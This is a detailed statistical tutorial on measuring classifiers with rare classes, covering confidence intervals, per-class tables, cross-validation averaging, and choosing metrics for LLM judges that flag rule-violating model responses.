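*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of test data for hate speech detectors. Its own set, revised in 2025, has 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The detectors' mean average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, 40% on academic data sets and 87.2% on functional tests, which are short examples written to check specific abilities.

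It is tempting to conclude that real tweets are much harder to classify, but average precision falls with prevalence even if the examples stay the same. Consider a hypothetical detector that scores 9.4% at 0.7% prevalence. Its precision is 40% for the first tenth of the hateful posts it finds, 15% for the next fifth and 3.4% for the rest. Converting each precision with the odds formula gives its average precision for other class mixes:

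| Share of hateful posts | Random ranking | Hypothetical detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.7% | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |

Differences in class mix alone could therefore produce gaps as large as those in HateDay. If an academic set had 10% hateful posts and the same kinds of examples as the random tweets, this detector would score 49% on it, more than the 40% that real detectors averaged. The two sets that Rahman and colleagues describe contain 14.1% and 31% hateful posts. Academic sets may be harder in one respect, because keyword searches pick up many harmless posts that look hateful.

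A fairer comparison would reweight the academic sets and functional tests to 0.7% hateful posts. Any remaining gap would come from differences in the examples or from sampling error. The sampling error could be large, because some of the random samples had as few as 31 hateful tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues have separate evidence that the choice of test examples matters. Many of the highest-scoring posts were offensive but not hateful. For example, a crude insult may not attack anyone for their religion or ethnicity. Such posts reduce precision, so a test set with too few of them makes a detector look more precise than it is.

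The targets of hate also differed. Academic data sets overrepresented some groups relative to their share of the hate in the random tweets, and underrepresented others that people attacked more often. If a detector is worse at recognizing hate against the underrepresented groups, its recall will be lower on natural data than on the academic sets. Reweighting the hateful and harmless classes as wholes corrects neither difference.

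The researchers chose the detectors in August 2024. They included two fairly small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, and Google's widely used moderation tool, Perspective. The newer GPT-5.1 had the same problem with precision in the 2026 moderation study, also led by Tonneau, although the two studies' test sets were not identical.

### Failing subtypes inside a rare class

A balanced set gives every class the same number of examples, but the subtypes within a class can still differ greatly in size. The recall of a class is a weighted average of the recalls of its subtypes, just as accuracy is a weighted average of the recalls of the classes. In the keyword example, the classifier catches 42% of direct threats and 2% of veiled ones. A balanced set with 1,000 randomly selected threats would have about 700 direct threats and 300 veiled ones, and readers couldn't tell from the reported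 recall of 30% that the classifier misses almost every veiled threat. If it missed all of them, macro recall over the three classes would fall by only 0.2 points.

Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, measured this effect on 16 data sets with many classes. In each, they merged the larger classes into one common class and the smaller ones into one rare class, and removed examples so that each subtype of the rare class was half the size of the one before. They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to tell the two classes apart.

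For each data set, they compared the score on the whole test set with the scores on the largest and smallest subtypes, each tested against the common class. Overall macro recall had a correlation of 0.97 with the score for the largest subtype, but only 0.56 with the score for the smallest. F1 gave similar results, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.49.

Part of this follows from the design, since making each subtype half the size of the one before gives the largest more than half of the rare examples. Even so, a developer who picked the classifier with the highest macro recall could easily pick one that fails on the smallest subtype.

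Bellinger and colleagues also recalculated the scores with every subtype weighted equally. Macro recall's correlation with the smallest subtype rose to 0.69, and its correlation with the largest fell to 0.88. On a set of images of letters, equal weighting lowered the *AUC* from 0.736 to 0.585. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random rare-class example higher than a random common-class one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier was therefore not much better than chance when each rare letter counted equally.

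Small subtypes are not always difficult. The weighted score was lower on about half of the data sets, almost the same on some, and higher on a few, because a small subtype happened to be easy to separate from the common class. The experiment used only one kind of classifier and artificial rare classes, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Balancing the training data by removing, duplicating or reweighting examples, or by creating artificial ones, made the overall score a worse guide to the smallest subtype. Without balancing, overall AUC's correlation with the score for the largest subtype was about 0.44 higher than its correlation with the score for the smallest. With balancing, the difference grew to about 0.70. The researchers suspect that these common methods reinforce the imbalance between subtypes.

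The researchers could weight the subtypes equally only because they had built the rare classes from known parts. Most data sets record that a message is a threat but not what kind, so someone has to define and label the subtypes before anyone can measure recall for each one.

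## How many rare-class examples does a per-class score need?

Suppose the team behind the message classifier has time to label only 1,000 test messages. A natural sample of that size contains about 900 routine messages, 90 complaints and 10 threats, although the number of threats could easily range from 4 to 17. If the classifier finds 3 of 10 threats, its measured recall is 30%, but a different ten threats might have given 10% or 50%.

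A balanced sample of the same size contains 333 threats. If the classifier finds 100 of them, measured recall is again 30%, but chance affects it much less.

### Confidence intervals for recall

A 95% confidence interval puts a range around a measured score. The method for calculating it should produce a range that contains the true value in about 95% of samples. For a share such as recall, the *Wilson interval* is a good choice. If the classifier labels x of a class's n test examples correctly, the ends of the interval are

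(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²)

where z is 1.96. For 3 threats out of 10 this gives 11% to 60%, and for 100 out of 333 it gives 25% to 35%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is the measured share p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly on small samples. If a classifier found all 10 of 10 threats, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, and the Wilson interval from 72% to 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier with a true recall of 95%. The Wald interval contained the true value in only 66% of samples with 20 examples of the class, and in 40% of samples with 10 examples. The Wilson interval contained it at least 89% of the time in the same simulations.

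The n in these formulas is the number of test examples of the class. The size of the whole test set does not enter into it. For precision, n is the number of examples that received the label. Anglin calculated how many examples a 95% interval of a given width needs, using a close relative of the Wilson interval:

| Expected recall | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% (or 30%) | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
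| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many examples. At 1% prevalence, a team would have to label about 32,000 natural messages to get the 320 threats in the first row.

A balanced sample avoids this work only if the team has another way to find threats, such as a file of messages that staff have already reported. Reported threats may be more obvious than the rest. If so, the confidence interval would be narrow but centered on the wrong score, because it accounts only for chance variation between samples.

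### The smallest class and macro recall

Macro recall is an average of K separate recalls, each measured on different examples. Its variance is therefore the sum of their variances divided by K²:

variance of macro recall = (1/K²) × sum over classes of R(1 − R)/n

Here R is the recall of a class and n its support. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of the variance. A small n makes a class's term large, so the rarest class usually dominates:

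| Class | Share of variance, natural sample | Share of variance, balanced sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine | 0.2% | 10% |
| Complaint | 6.6% | 35% |
| Threat | 93.2% | 55% |
| Standard error of macro recall | 5.0 points | 1.1 points |

On the natural sample, macro recall is 70%, give or take about 10 points, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from having only ten threats in the sample. Adding ten more threats would reduce the standard error from 5.0 points to 3.7, while adding 1,000 routine messages would leave it at 5.0.

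Accuracy on natural data depends mostly on routine messages, so the natural sample gives a more precise estimate of it. The standard error is 0.7 points on the natural sample and 1.0 on the balanced sample after reweighting.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between scores using real models. They took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks, used them to simulate thousands of test sets, and checked how often various intervals contained the true score. Macro-averaged scores needed more test cases than micro-averaged ones before the intervals became reliable. Across all their settings, which also included outlining organs and tumours, the number needed ranged from a few dozen to several thousand.

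### The cost to precision

The balanced sample has 333 threats and 333 routine messages, and the classifier wrongly labels about 3 of the routine messages as threats. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 333 is 0.3% to 2.6%. Routine messages make up 90% of natural data, so even small changes in this error rate have a large effect on precision for threats. With the other error rates held fixed, that precision on natural data would be 45% at the lower end of the interval and 11% at the upper end.

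The classifier wrongly labels about 9 of the natural sample's 900 routine messages as threats. The interval for that rate is 0.5% to 1.9%, which would put precision between 14% and 35% if recall were known. But the sample has only ten threats, so recall is uncertain too. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, the approximate interval for precision is 9% to 48% on the natural sample and 10% to 45% on the balanced one, so the team can't estimate precision closely from either.

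The error in estimated precision depends on the relative error in each rate. For a small false positive rate, the relative error depends almost entirely on how many false alarms the test produced. Ten false alarms give a relative standard error of about 32%, and a hundred give about 10%.

### A limit on the error in precision

Brabec and colleagues proved a limit on the error in precision, given the relative errors in recall and the false positive rate. Suppose recall and the false positive rate each lie within some margin of their measured values. The relative margins, c₁ and c₂, are these margins divided by the measured values, and both must be below 1. Then for any prevalence, the highest and lowest possible precision differ by at most the larger of c₁ and c₂.

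The proof uses the fact that precision depends on the two rates only through their ratio. Precision is highest when recall is at the top of its range and the false positive rate at the bottom, and lowest in the opposite case. Brabec and colleagues found the prevalence at which these two extremes are furthest apart. If D is the gap at that point, then

((1 − D)/(1 + D))² = (1 − c₁)/(1 + c₁) × (1 − c₂)/(1 + c₂)

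If c₁ and c₂ are equal, D equals both of them. If one is smaller, D falls below the larger one.

In their example, recall is 60% ± 6 points and the false positive rate is 0.1% ± 0.01 points. Both relative margins are 10%, so precision can vary by at most 10 points. If the margin on the false positive rate grows to 0.05 points, still small in absolute terms, that limit rises to 50 points. The exact formula gives a maximum of 31 points for this wider margin, at a prevalence of about 0.15%.

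If the two 95% intervals come from separate examples, both contain their true values at least 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so the limit on precision holds with at least 90% confidence.

A team can also use the exact formula to work out how many more examples to collect. With 333 threats, the relative margin on recall is about 16%. The relative margin on the false positive rate can then be at most 23.5% if the range of precision is to stay within 20 points at every prevalence. If the false positive rate is 1%, that takes about 6,900 messages that are not threats, compared with 9,500 under the simpler theorem. Neither the formula nor the theorem can be used with only three false alarms, as in the balanced sample of 1,000, because the usual margin is larger than the false positive rate itself.

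### Splitting a labelling budget

When the aim is to measure precision, the best way to divide a fixed budget follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Taking logarithms turns the ratio R ÷ FPR into a difference, so the variances of the two parts add up. With n₁ examples of the class and n₂ others, the variance of the log odds is approximately

(1 − R)/(R × n₁) + (1 − FPR)/(FPR × n₂)

For a fixed total, this is smallest when

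n₁/n₂ = √( (1 − R)/R ÷ (1 − FPR)/FPR )

With a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, the best ratio of threats to other messages is about 0.15, which splits 1,000 messages into 133 threats and 867 others. The others should keep their natural mix of routine messages and complaints.

The same method works for other scores. For macro recall, the number of examples in each class should be proportional to √(R(1 − R)). For accuracy on natural data, it should be proportional to the class's prevalence times √(R(1 − R)).

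**Best split of 1,000 messages for each purpose**

| Score to measure | Routine | Complaint | Threat | 95% margin or interval: natural sample | Balanced sample | Best split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall for threats | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 11% to 60% | 25% to 35% | 27% to 33% |
| Macro recall | 192 | 359 | 449 | ±10 points | ±2.2 points | ±2.1 points |
| Precision for threats in use | 788 | 79 | 133 | 9% to 48% | 10% to 45% | 13% to 38% |
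| Accuracy in use | 825 | 154 | 21 | ±1.4 points | ±1.9 points | ±1.3 points |

A balanced sample is almost ideal for measuring macro recall, and a natural one for accuracy. Measuring precision for a rare class needs a sample with far more threats than a natural one but many more routine messages than a balanced one.

These splits depend on error rates that the team does not know, so it has to guess them or label a small pilot sample first. A rough guess is usually good enough, since moderate departures from the best split widen the intervals only slightly. With 200 threats and 800 other messages, for example, the interval for precision would still be 13% to 38%, and recall for threats would have a margin of about 6 points. That is a sensible split for a team that cares about both scores.

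### Confidence intervals for macro F1

Macro F1 is harder to handle because one wrong label affects the F1 of two classes. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derived large-sample intervals for both formulas that go by the name. For the usual one, their calculation amounts to working out how much each test example pushes the score up or down. Let s be a class's share of the true classes plus its share of the labels. Then

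- a correctly labelled example of class i contributes 2(1 − F1ᵢ) ÷ (K × sᵢ)
- an example of class j labelled i contributes −(F1ᵢ/sᵢ + F1ⱼ/sⱼ) ÷ K

The standard error of macro F1 is the standard deviation of these contributions divided by the square root of the number of test examples.

In the natural sample of 1,000 messages, correctly labelling one more threat would raise macro F1 by about 0.02, while correctly labelling one more routine message would raise it by about 0.00001. The three threats that the classifier finds account for 76% of the variance in macro F1. Macro F1 is 0.669, with a standard error of 0.043 and an interval of 0.59 to 0.75.

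The method relies on a large sample. Takahashi and colleagues simulated a dataset with one class at 80% and two at 10% each. The 95% intervals contained the true macro F1 only 79% of the time with 25 examples, 86% with 50, 91% with 100 (only about ten from each small class) and 94% with 500.

Their formula also assumes a single random sample in which the class counts vary by chance. In a balanced set the developers fix those counts, so the variance has to be calculated within each class and then combined. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (2026) does this for the F1 of one class, treating correct labels and false alarms as separate random counts. For the balanced sample of 1,000 messages, reweighted to natural proportions, the within-class calculation gives a standard error of 0.025 for macro F1. If its threats are typical, the balanced sample therefore measures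 even the natural-data macro F1 more accurately than the natural sample does.

The Python library *confidenceinterval* implements Takahashi and colleagues' method, and *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (2026) used it for F1. The bootstrap is another option. It draws many new samples from the test set with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Anglin found that with 10% positives and 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap interval for F1 rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary example to each of the four cells of the two-class confusion matrix before resampling brought coverage close to 95% in almost every case.

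### Several messages from the same sender

All these formulas assume the test examples are independent. If one person sent 50 of the 333 threats, and the classifier performs poorly on that person's style, those 50 results provide much less information than results on 50 threats from different people.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the average number of examples per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If the threats came from people who sent about ten each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 333 threats would give about as much precision as 175 independent ones, and the interval for recall would widen from 25%–35% to 24%–37%. In one of Anglin's simulations, with about 30 texts per person and ρ near 0.11, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65%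 of the time.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) extended the macro F1 calculation to grouped data in *Beyond Point Estimates* by adding up each person's contributions, then measuring how much the totals vary between people. In simulations with strong similarity within groups, ordinary 95% intervals for macro F1 contained the true value only 36% to 44% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for the corrected intervals.

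The correction changed the conclusion in a test on real data. Hong and colleagues trained a small model to recognize activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors, then used data from 25 people to test whether its macro F1 exceeded a target of 0.755. It scored 0.774. Treating all the recordings as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and strong evidence that the model had exceeded the target. With the corrected standard error of 0.020, the evidence was no longer convincing.

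Even the corrected intervals are unreliable when a class is rare and there are few groups. With 1% prevalence, strong similarity within groups and 25 groups, they contained the true F1 less than half the time. With 200 groups, they still did so only 80% to 82% of the time. A team collecting rare examples should therefore look for more senders before collecting more messages from the same ones.

### Averaging F1 over cross-validation folds

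When a rare class has too few examples for a separate test set, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, train a classifier on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Each fold then has only a few rare examples, and how researchers combine the results can greatly affect the score.

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give a real example from text classification, with 15 positives among 1,504 documents:

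| Fold | Positives | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 0.50 |
| All folds pooled | 15 | 14 | 19 | 42% | 93% | 0.58 |

Averaging the four F1 scores gives 0.69. Averaging precision and recall first and then calculating F1 gives 0.73. Adding up the counts and calculating F1 once gives 0.58. Published papers have used all three methods, often without specifying which.

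To find out which method came closest to the true F1, Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times on sets of 1,000 cases, using a classifier whose F1 they knew. Only pooling the counts gave an almost unbiased result. Averaging fold scores tends to underestimate F1, because missing one positive in a small fold lowers F1 more than finding one extra raises it. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, since averaging and pooling give the same result when the folds are equal in size.

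The differences grow when a classifier labels nothing positive in some fold, which leaves precision undefined. Some software counts that fold's F1 as zero, and some leaves the fold out. In another example from the paper, with 16 positives and no false alarms, the average F1 was 0.67 when the fold counted as zero and 0.89 when it was left out. The pooled F1 was 0.77.

Random folds may also contain no positives. With ten folds and 10 positives, at least one fold will almost certainly have none, and with 30 positives the chance of this is still over a third. *Stratified* cross-validation prevents this by spreading each class evenly over the folds, but an even spread is often impossible when examples can have several labels. For macro F1, the safest procedure is to add up the confusion matrices of all folds, calculate each class's F1 from the total, and then average over the classes.

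### Classes that are missing from the test set

An ordinary small test set can lack a class too. A natural sample of 100 messages has a 37% chance of containing no threats. Recall for threats is then undefined, and the macro averages depend on how the software handles the undefined value.

By default, the macro F1 function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, averages over every class that appears in the true or predicted labels. Suppose the 100 messages include no threats, and F1 is 0.96 for routine messages and 0.78 for complaints. If the classifier never predicts "threat", the function averages two classes and returns 0.87. If it labels a single routine message "threat", the average also includes that class, with an F1 of zero, and macro F1 drops to about 0.58. The library's balanced accuracy function leaves out any class with no true examples, so the two scores can cover different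 numbers of classes.

Passing the software a fixed list of classes keeps the average over the same classes, but it gives every absent class a zero regardless of how well the classifier performs. It is better to name the absent classes, report their recall as "not measured", and state how many classes the average covers.

### The worst of many classes

Chance alone can give a class the lowest score in a long table. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 80% for each of 100 classes, and the test set has 20 examples of each. The worst class will typically have a measured recall of about 55%, and there is a 69% chance that at least one class will have a measured recall of 100%.

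Per-class scores are less reliable when a balanced test set has very few examples per class. iNaturalist 2018 has only three test images per species, so about 220 of its 8,142 species would score zero by chance even if every species had a true recall of 70%.

In a table of 100 classes, about five of the ordinary 95% intervals will miss the true value. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (2025) gives formulas for joint intervals, which are wider so that all of them contain their true values at once about 95% of the time. A simple, cautious alternative for K classes is to divide the permitted 5% error by K and calculate each interval at that stricter level. A team that wants to know whether the worst class is really bad should test it again on new examples, because it was chosen partly for its low score on the first test.

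### A per-class table for the message classifier

The balanced test set of 3,000 messages supports a table like this one:

| Class | Support | Recall (95% interval) | Wrong uses of label | Prevalence in use | Precision in use (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 1,000 | 96% (95–97%) | 650 | 90% | 97.9% (97.7–98.1%) |
| Complaint | 1,000 | 84% (82–86%) | 230 | 9% | 72% (65–78%) |
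| Threat | 1,000 | 30% (27–33%) | 20 | 1% | 23% (15–35%) |

The recall intervals use the Wilson formula, and the precision intervals use the log odds. Precision for threats is very uncertain even with 1,000 examples of each class because it depends on a count of only 20 false alarms, shown in the column of wrong labels. Prevalence needs its own column because the precision figures depend on it, and their intervals are calculated as if it were known. Publishing the confusion matrix alongside the table lets readers do their own calculations.

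With hundreds of classes, a full table is too long to read and most of its rows are too uncertain to interpret. The main text can instead give average recall for groups of classes, such as many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot, with the number of classes and test examples in each. On ImageNet-LT, a recall of 14% for a single class with 50 test images has a margin of error of about 10 points, while the average for about 135 few-shot classes has a margin of less than 1 point.

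Group averages can hide a class that fails completely, so the text should also show how recall is distributed across classes, for example by stating how many fall below 20%. Classes whose failure would be especially harmful should have their own rows with support and intervals, and authors should choose these classes before seeing the results. The complete per-class table and confusion matrix can go in a separate file.

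## Which score should decide between two classifiers?

A per-class table can show that one classifier finds more of a rare class while another raises fewer false alarms. A team that can use only one has to choose, and which classifier ranks higher often depends on the score the team uses.

### Two judges and 1,000 responses

Developers of language models want to know how often each model breaks a rule, for example by giving dangerous advice. Reading thousands of responses takes too long, so they often have another language model, called a *judge*, label each response as a violation or not. The judge is a classifier, and violations are usually its rare class.

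Collot and colleagues, most of them researchers at Meta, compared two candidate judges on 1,000 responses with known labels, of which 83 were violations:

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Harmless responses passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 784 |
| Judge B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 848 |

Judge A has higher recall (76% against 57%), but Judge B has higher *specificity* (92% against 85%). Specificity is the share of examples outside a class that do not receive its label, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

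The table below gives four scores for each judge, first on the original responses and then after reweighting them so that half are violations.

| Score | A, 8.3% violations | B, 8.3% violations | A, 50% violations | B, 50% violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| F1 for violations | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Macro recall | 80.7% | 74.6% | 80.7% | 74.6% |

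On the original responses, B is ahead on every score except macro recall. With equal classes, A is ahead on all four, so the scores disagree only because of the class mix. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) found similar agreement between scores across 231 combinations of recall and specificity at 50% prevalence. Accuracy, which equals macro recall at that prevalence, had a correlation of at least 0.99 with Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, both discussed below.

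A judge that never flagged anything would have 91.7% accuracy, more than A or B. But A's 6-point lead in macro recall is uncertain. Its margin of error is about 7 points if the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, and it is that large mostly because there are only 83 violations.

### How a judge shrinks the difference between models

Collot and colleagues recommend macro recall because the developers want to use the judge to compare models. The judge therefore has to preserve the differences between the models' violation rates.

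Suppose a model's true violation rate is x, and the judge has recall R and false positive rate FPR. Then

measured rate = R × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + (R − FPR) × x

If the judge has the same error rates on two models, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the first term:

measured difference = (R − FPR) × true difference

The factor R − FPR is *Youden's J*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It equals recall plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. With two classes, macro recall is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so the two scores rank judges in the same order.

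Judge A has a J of 0.61 and Judge B 0.49. If two models have true violation rates of 5% and 10%, their measured rates are 17.6% and 20.6% with A, and 10.0% and 12.4% with B. The true difference is 5 points, but the measured difference is 3.1 points with A and 2.5 with B.

This derivation is correct, but it leaves out sampling error. A judge with many false alarms also produces a noisier count, which can cancel the benefit of a larger difference. With either judge, a developer would need about 2,600 responses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two models at the 5% significance level, compared with about 430 with perfect labels. These figures assume separate prompts for each model. When both violation rates are below about 7%, a developer needs slightly fewer responses with B than with A.

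In another example from the same paper, one judge, here called C, has 25% recall and a 2.5% false positive rate, while judge D has 20% recall and no false positives. Collot and colleagues consider C better because its J is higher, 0.225 against 0.200. But if two models have violation rates of 15% and 25%, detecting the difference takes about 2,000 responses per model with C and 1,500 with D. J measures how much of the true difference remains after judging, which is only part of what determines whether a developer can detect it.

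### The simulation of 100,000 scenarios

Collot and colleagues also tested the scores in a simulation that did include sampling error. Each of the 100,000 scenarios had three judges, with recall and false positive rate drawn at random from 0 to 1, and five models, with violation rates drawn at random from 1% to 50%. The best judge in a scenario was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. The researchers then scored the judges on a separate labelled set and checked how often the highest-scoring judge was also the best.

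| Score used to choose | Best judge chosen | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Macro recall | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 for violations | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Macro recall also had the smallest average loss when the researchers changed the share of violations in the labelled set. Accuracy's loss was more than twice as large on sets with 0.5% to 5% violations as on sets with 30% to 70%. Labelling more examples helped every score, but made little difference beyond 1,000 to 2,000 examples.

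The simulated judges are very unlike the ones a developer would consider. Their recall and false positive rate are independent and uniform, so half of them flag harmless responses more often than violations. In one out of eight scenarios, all three judges are worse than guessing. Such judges tend to rank the models in reverse order, but they are easy to identify because their J is negative.

Accuracy and F1 can fail to expose a very poor judge. If 10% of items are violations, a judge with 2% recall and a 5% false positive rate has 85.7% accuracy, while one with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate has only 80%. Some of macro recall's advantage in the simulation must therefore come from cases where the other scores select a judge that nobody would shortlist. Collot and colleagues do not report a version of the simulation limited to competent judges, where the choice would be more like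 the one between A and B.

Many of the simulated models also break the rule in a quarter or more of their responses, and false alarms do less damage at those rates than when violations are rare. The success rates are hard to interpret exactly. Five models form only ten pairs, so good judges will often tie or win by luck, and the paper gives two different sets of sample sizes for the same results (200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples in the main text, 2,000 of each in the appendix).

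### Judges that treat models differently

The formula for the measured difference assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example when a judge favours responses from a related model. If Judge A's false positive rate were 17.7% on the safer of the two models above and 14.5% on the other, that small gap would be enough to eliminate the measured difference between them.

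Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the judges' J separately on exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges had to decide whether each answer was correct.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
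| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in mathematics could be due to chance, but those in biology are too large for that.

Developers can try to correct a judge's measured rate by turning the formula around:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction of this kind, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test results and the judge's error rates. The correction needs a set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Using one such set for all models saves work, but Fiedler found a case where this made the more accurate model appear less accurate, with high confidence.

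Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so a high J is useful even when the developer has plenty of responses. The developer still has to measure J on each model, because an average over all models could hide a difference as large as the one in biology.

### When people review every flag

Precision should decide when a judge's flags go to human reviewers, who decide what to do about each flagged response but don't have time to read them all. Judge A's flags include 63 violations and 133 false alarms, while Judge B's include 47 violations and 69 false alarms. If the reviewers have time for only 100 flags, they would find about 41 violations among Judge B's and 32 among Judge A's.

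If they can read every flag, the choice depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Switching from B to A catches 16 more violations and adds 64 false alarms, or four for each additional violation caught. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 1,000 responses, with each false alarm counted as 1.

| Cost of a missed violation | Judge A | Judge B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
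|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 153 | 105 | 83 | 917 |
| 2 | 173 | 141 | 166 | 917 |
| 4 | 213 | 213 | 332 | 917 |
| 10 | 333 | 429 | 830 | 917 |
| 50 | 1,133 | 1,869 | 4,150 | 917 |

B is the best option when a miss is between about 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and A is best when a miss is between 4 and 39 times as bad. Outside those ranges, the team would do better using neither.

These limits apply only when 8.3% of responses are violations. If 1% were violations, switching from B to A would add about 36 false alarms for each additional violation caught, so a miss would have to be much more serious to justify the switch.

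In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) argues that expected cost should replace most of the usual scores. Expected cost is the cost of each kind of mistake times how often it happens, added up over all kinds. Ferrer also divides it by the expected cost of the best program that always makes the same decision, so a result above 1 means the classifier is worse than ignoring the data. When a miss costs the same as a false alarm, this ratio is 1.84 for Judge A and 1.27 for Judge B.

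Accuracy and macro recall are special cases of expected cost. Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, while macro recall weights each mistake in inverse proportion to the prevalence of its true class. With 83 violations among 1,000 responses, a miss has the same weight in macro recall as 11 false alarms (917 ÷ 83). That ratio is well above the break-even point of 4, so A has the higher macro recall.

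Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, raises this point against using J to set thresholds for medical tests. J gives one missed patient the same weight as three false alarms when prevalence is 25%, and one false alarm the same weight as three missed patients when it is 75%. A doctor is unlikely to weigh the two mistakes differently just because a disease is more common in one group than another. Smits accepts that the implied weighting can be reasonable in screening, where the disease is rare and a positive result only leads to a further examination.

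The exact harm from each type of error is often hard to state, but the team can choose between A and B without knowing it. The team only has to decide whether catching one more violation is worth four more false alarms.

None of this contradicts the derivation of J, which is about comparing models. In such a comparison nobody reads the individual flags, and false alarms matter only because they affect the measured rates.

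### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Another widely used score is the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC. With two classes, it is the ordinary correlation between the true class and the classifier's label, both written as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, recommended it over accuracy and F1 because a high value requires good results in all four cells of the confusion matrix.

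Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, extended the argument to macro recall and J. They show that

MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) ÷ (q(1 − q)))

where π is the prevalence of the positive class and q is the share of examples labelled positive. Their case rests on four rates: recall, specificity, precision and the share of negative labels that are right. A high MCC guarantees that all four are high. A high J guarantees only three, and with a rare class the exception is precision.

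In one of their examples, a classifier finds 100 of 101 positives but also labels 5,000 of 99,900 negatives as positive. J is 0.94, yet only 2% of the items labeled positive are actually positive. The MCC of 0.14 reflects this problem, but readers could easily take it to mean that the classifier is hardly better than guessing. Reporting precision would be clearer.

Chicco and colleagues themselves advise against comparing MCC across data sets and recommend J instead. A classifier with 70% recall and 70% specificity has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced set. A classifier with 80% for both is better on each class, but its MCC is only 0.3 on a set with 5% positives.

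Opitz also objects that MCC favours classifiers that predict some classes more often than others, whatever the class mix of the data. Ferrer gives an example with 500 examples of each class. A classifier that gets a quarter of each class wrong has an MCC of 0.50, while one that gets half of one class wrong and none of the other has 0.58. J is 0.50 for both. Opitz finds MCC hard to interpret as well, even when the classes are reweighted to equal size.

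With three or more classes, MCC can also rise when a classifier makes more mistakes. Suppose a test set has 90 routine messages and 10 complaints, and the classifier labels 10% of each class as "complaint" and the rest as "routine". The labels are unrelated to the true classes, so MCC is 0. Now add ten threats, all of which the classifier labels "complaint". Accuracy falls from 82% to 75%, but MCC rises to 0.19, because a "complaint" label now indicates that a message is probably not routine. It is odd for a score to reward ten wrong labels, even though the information they add may be useful.

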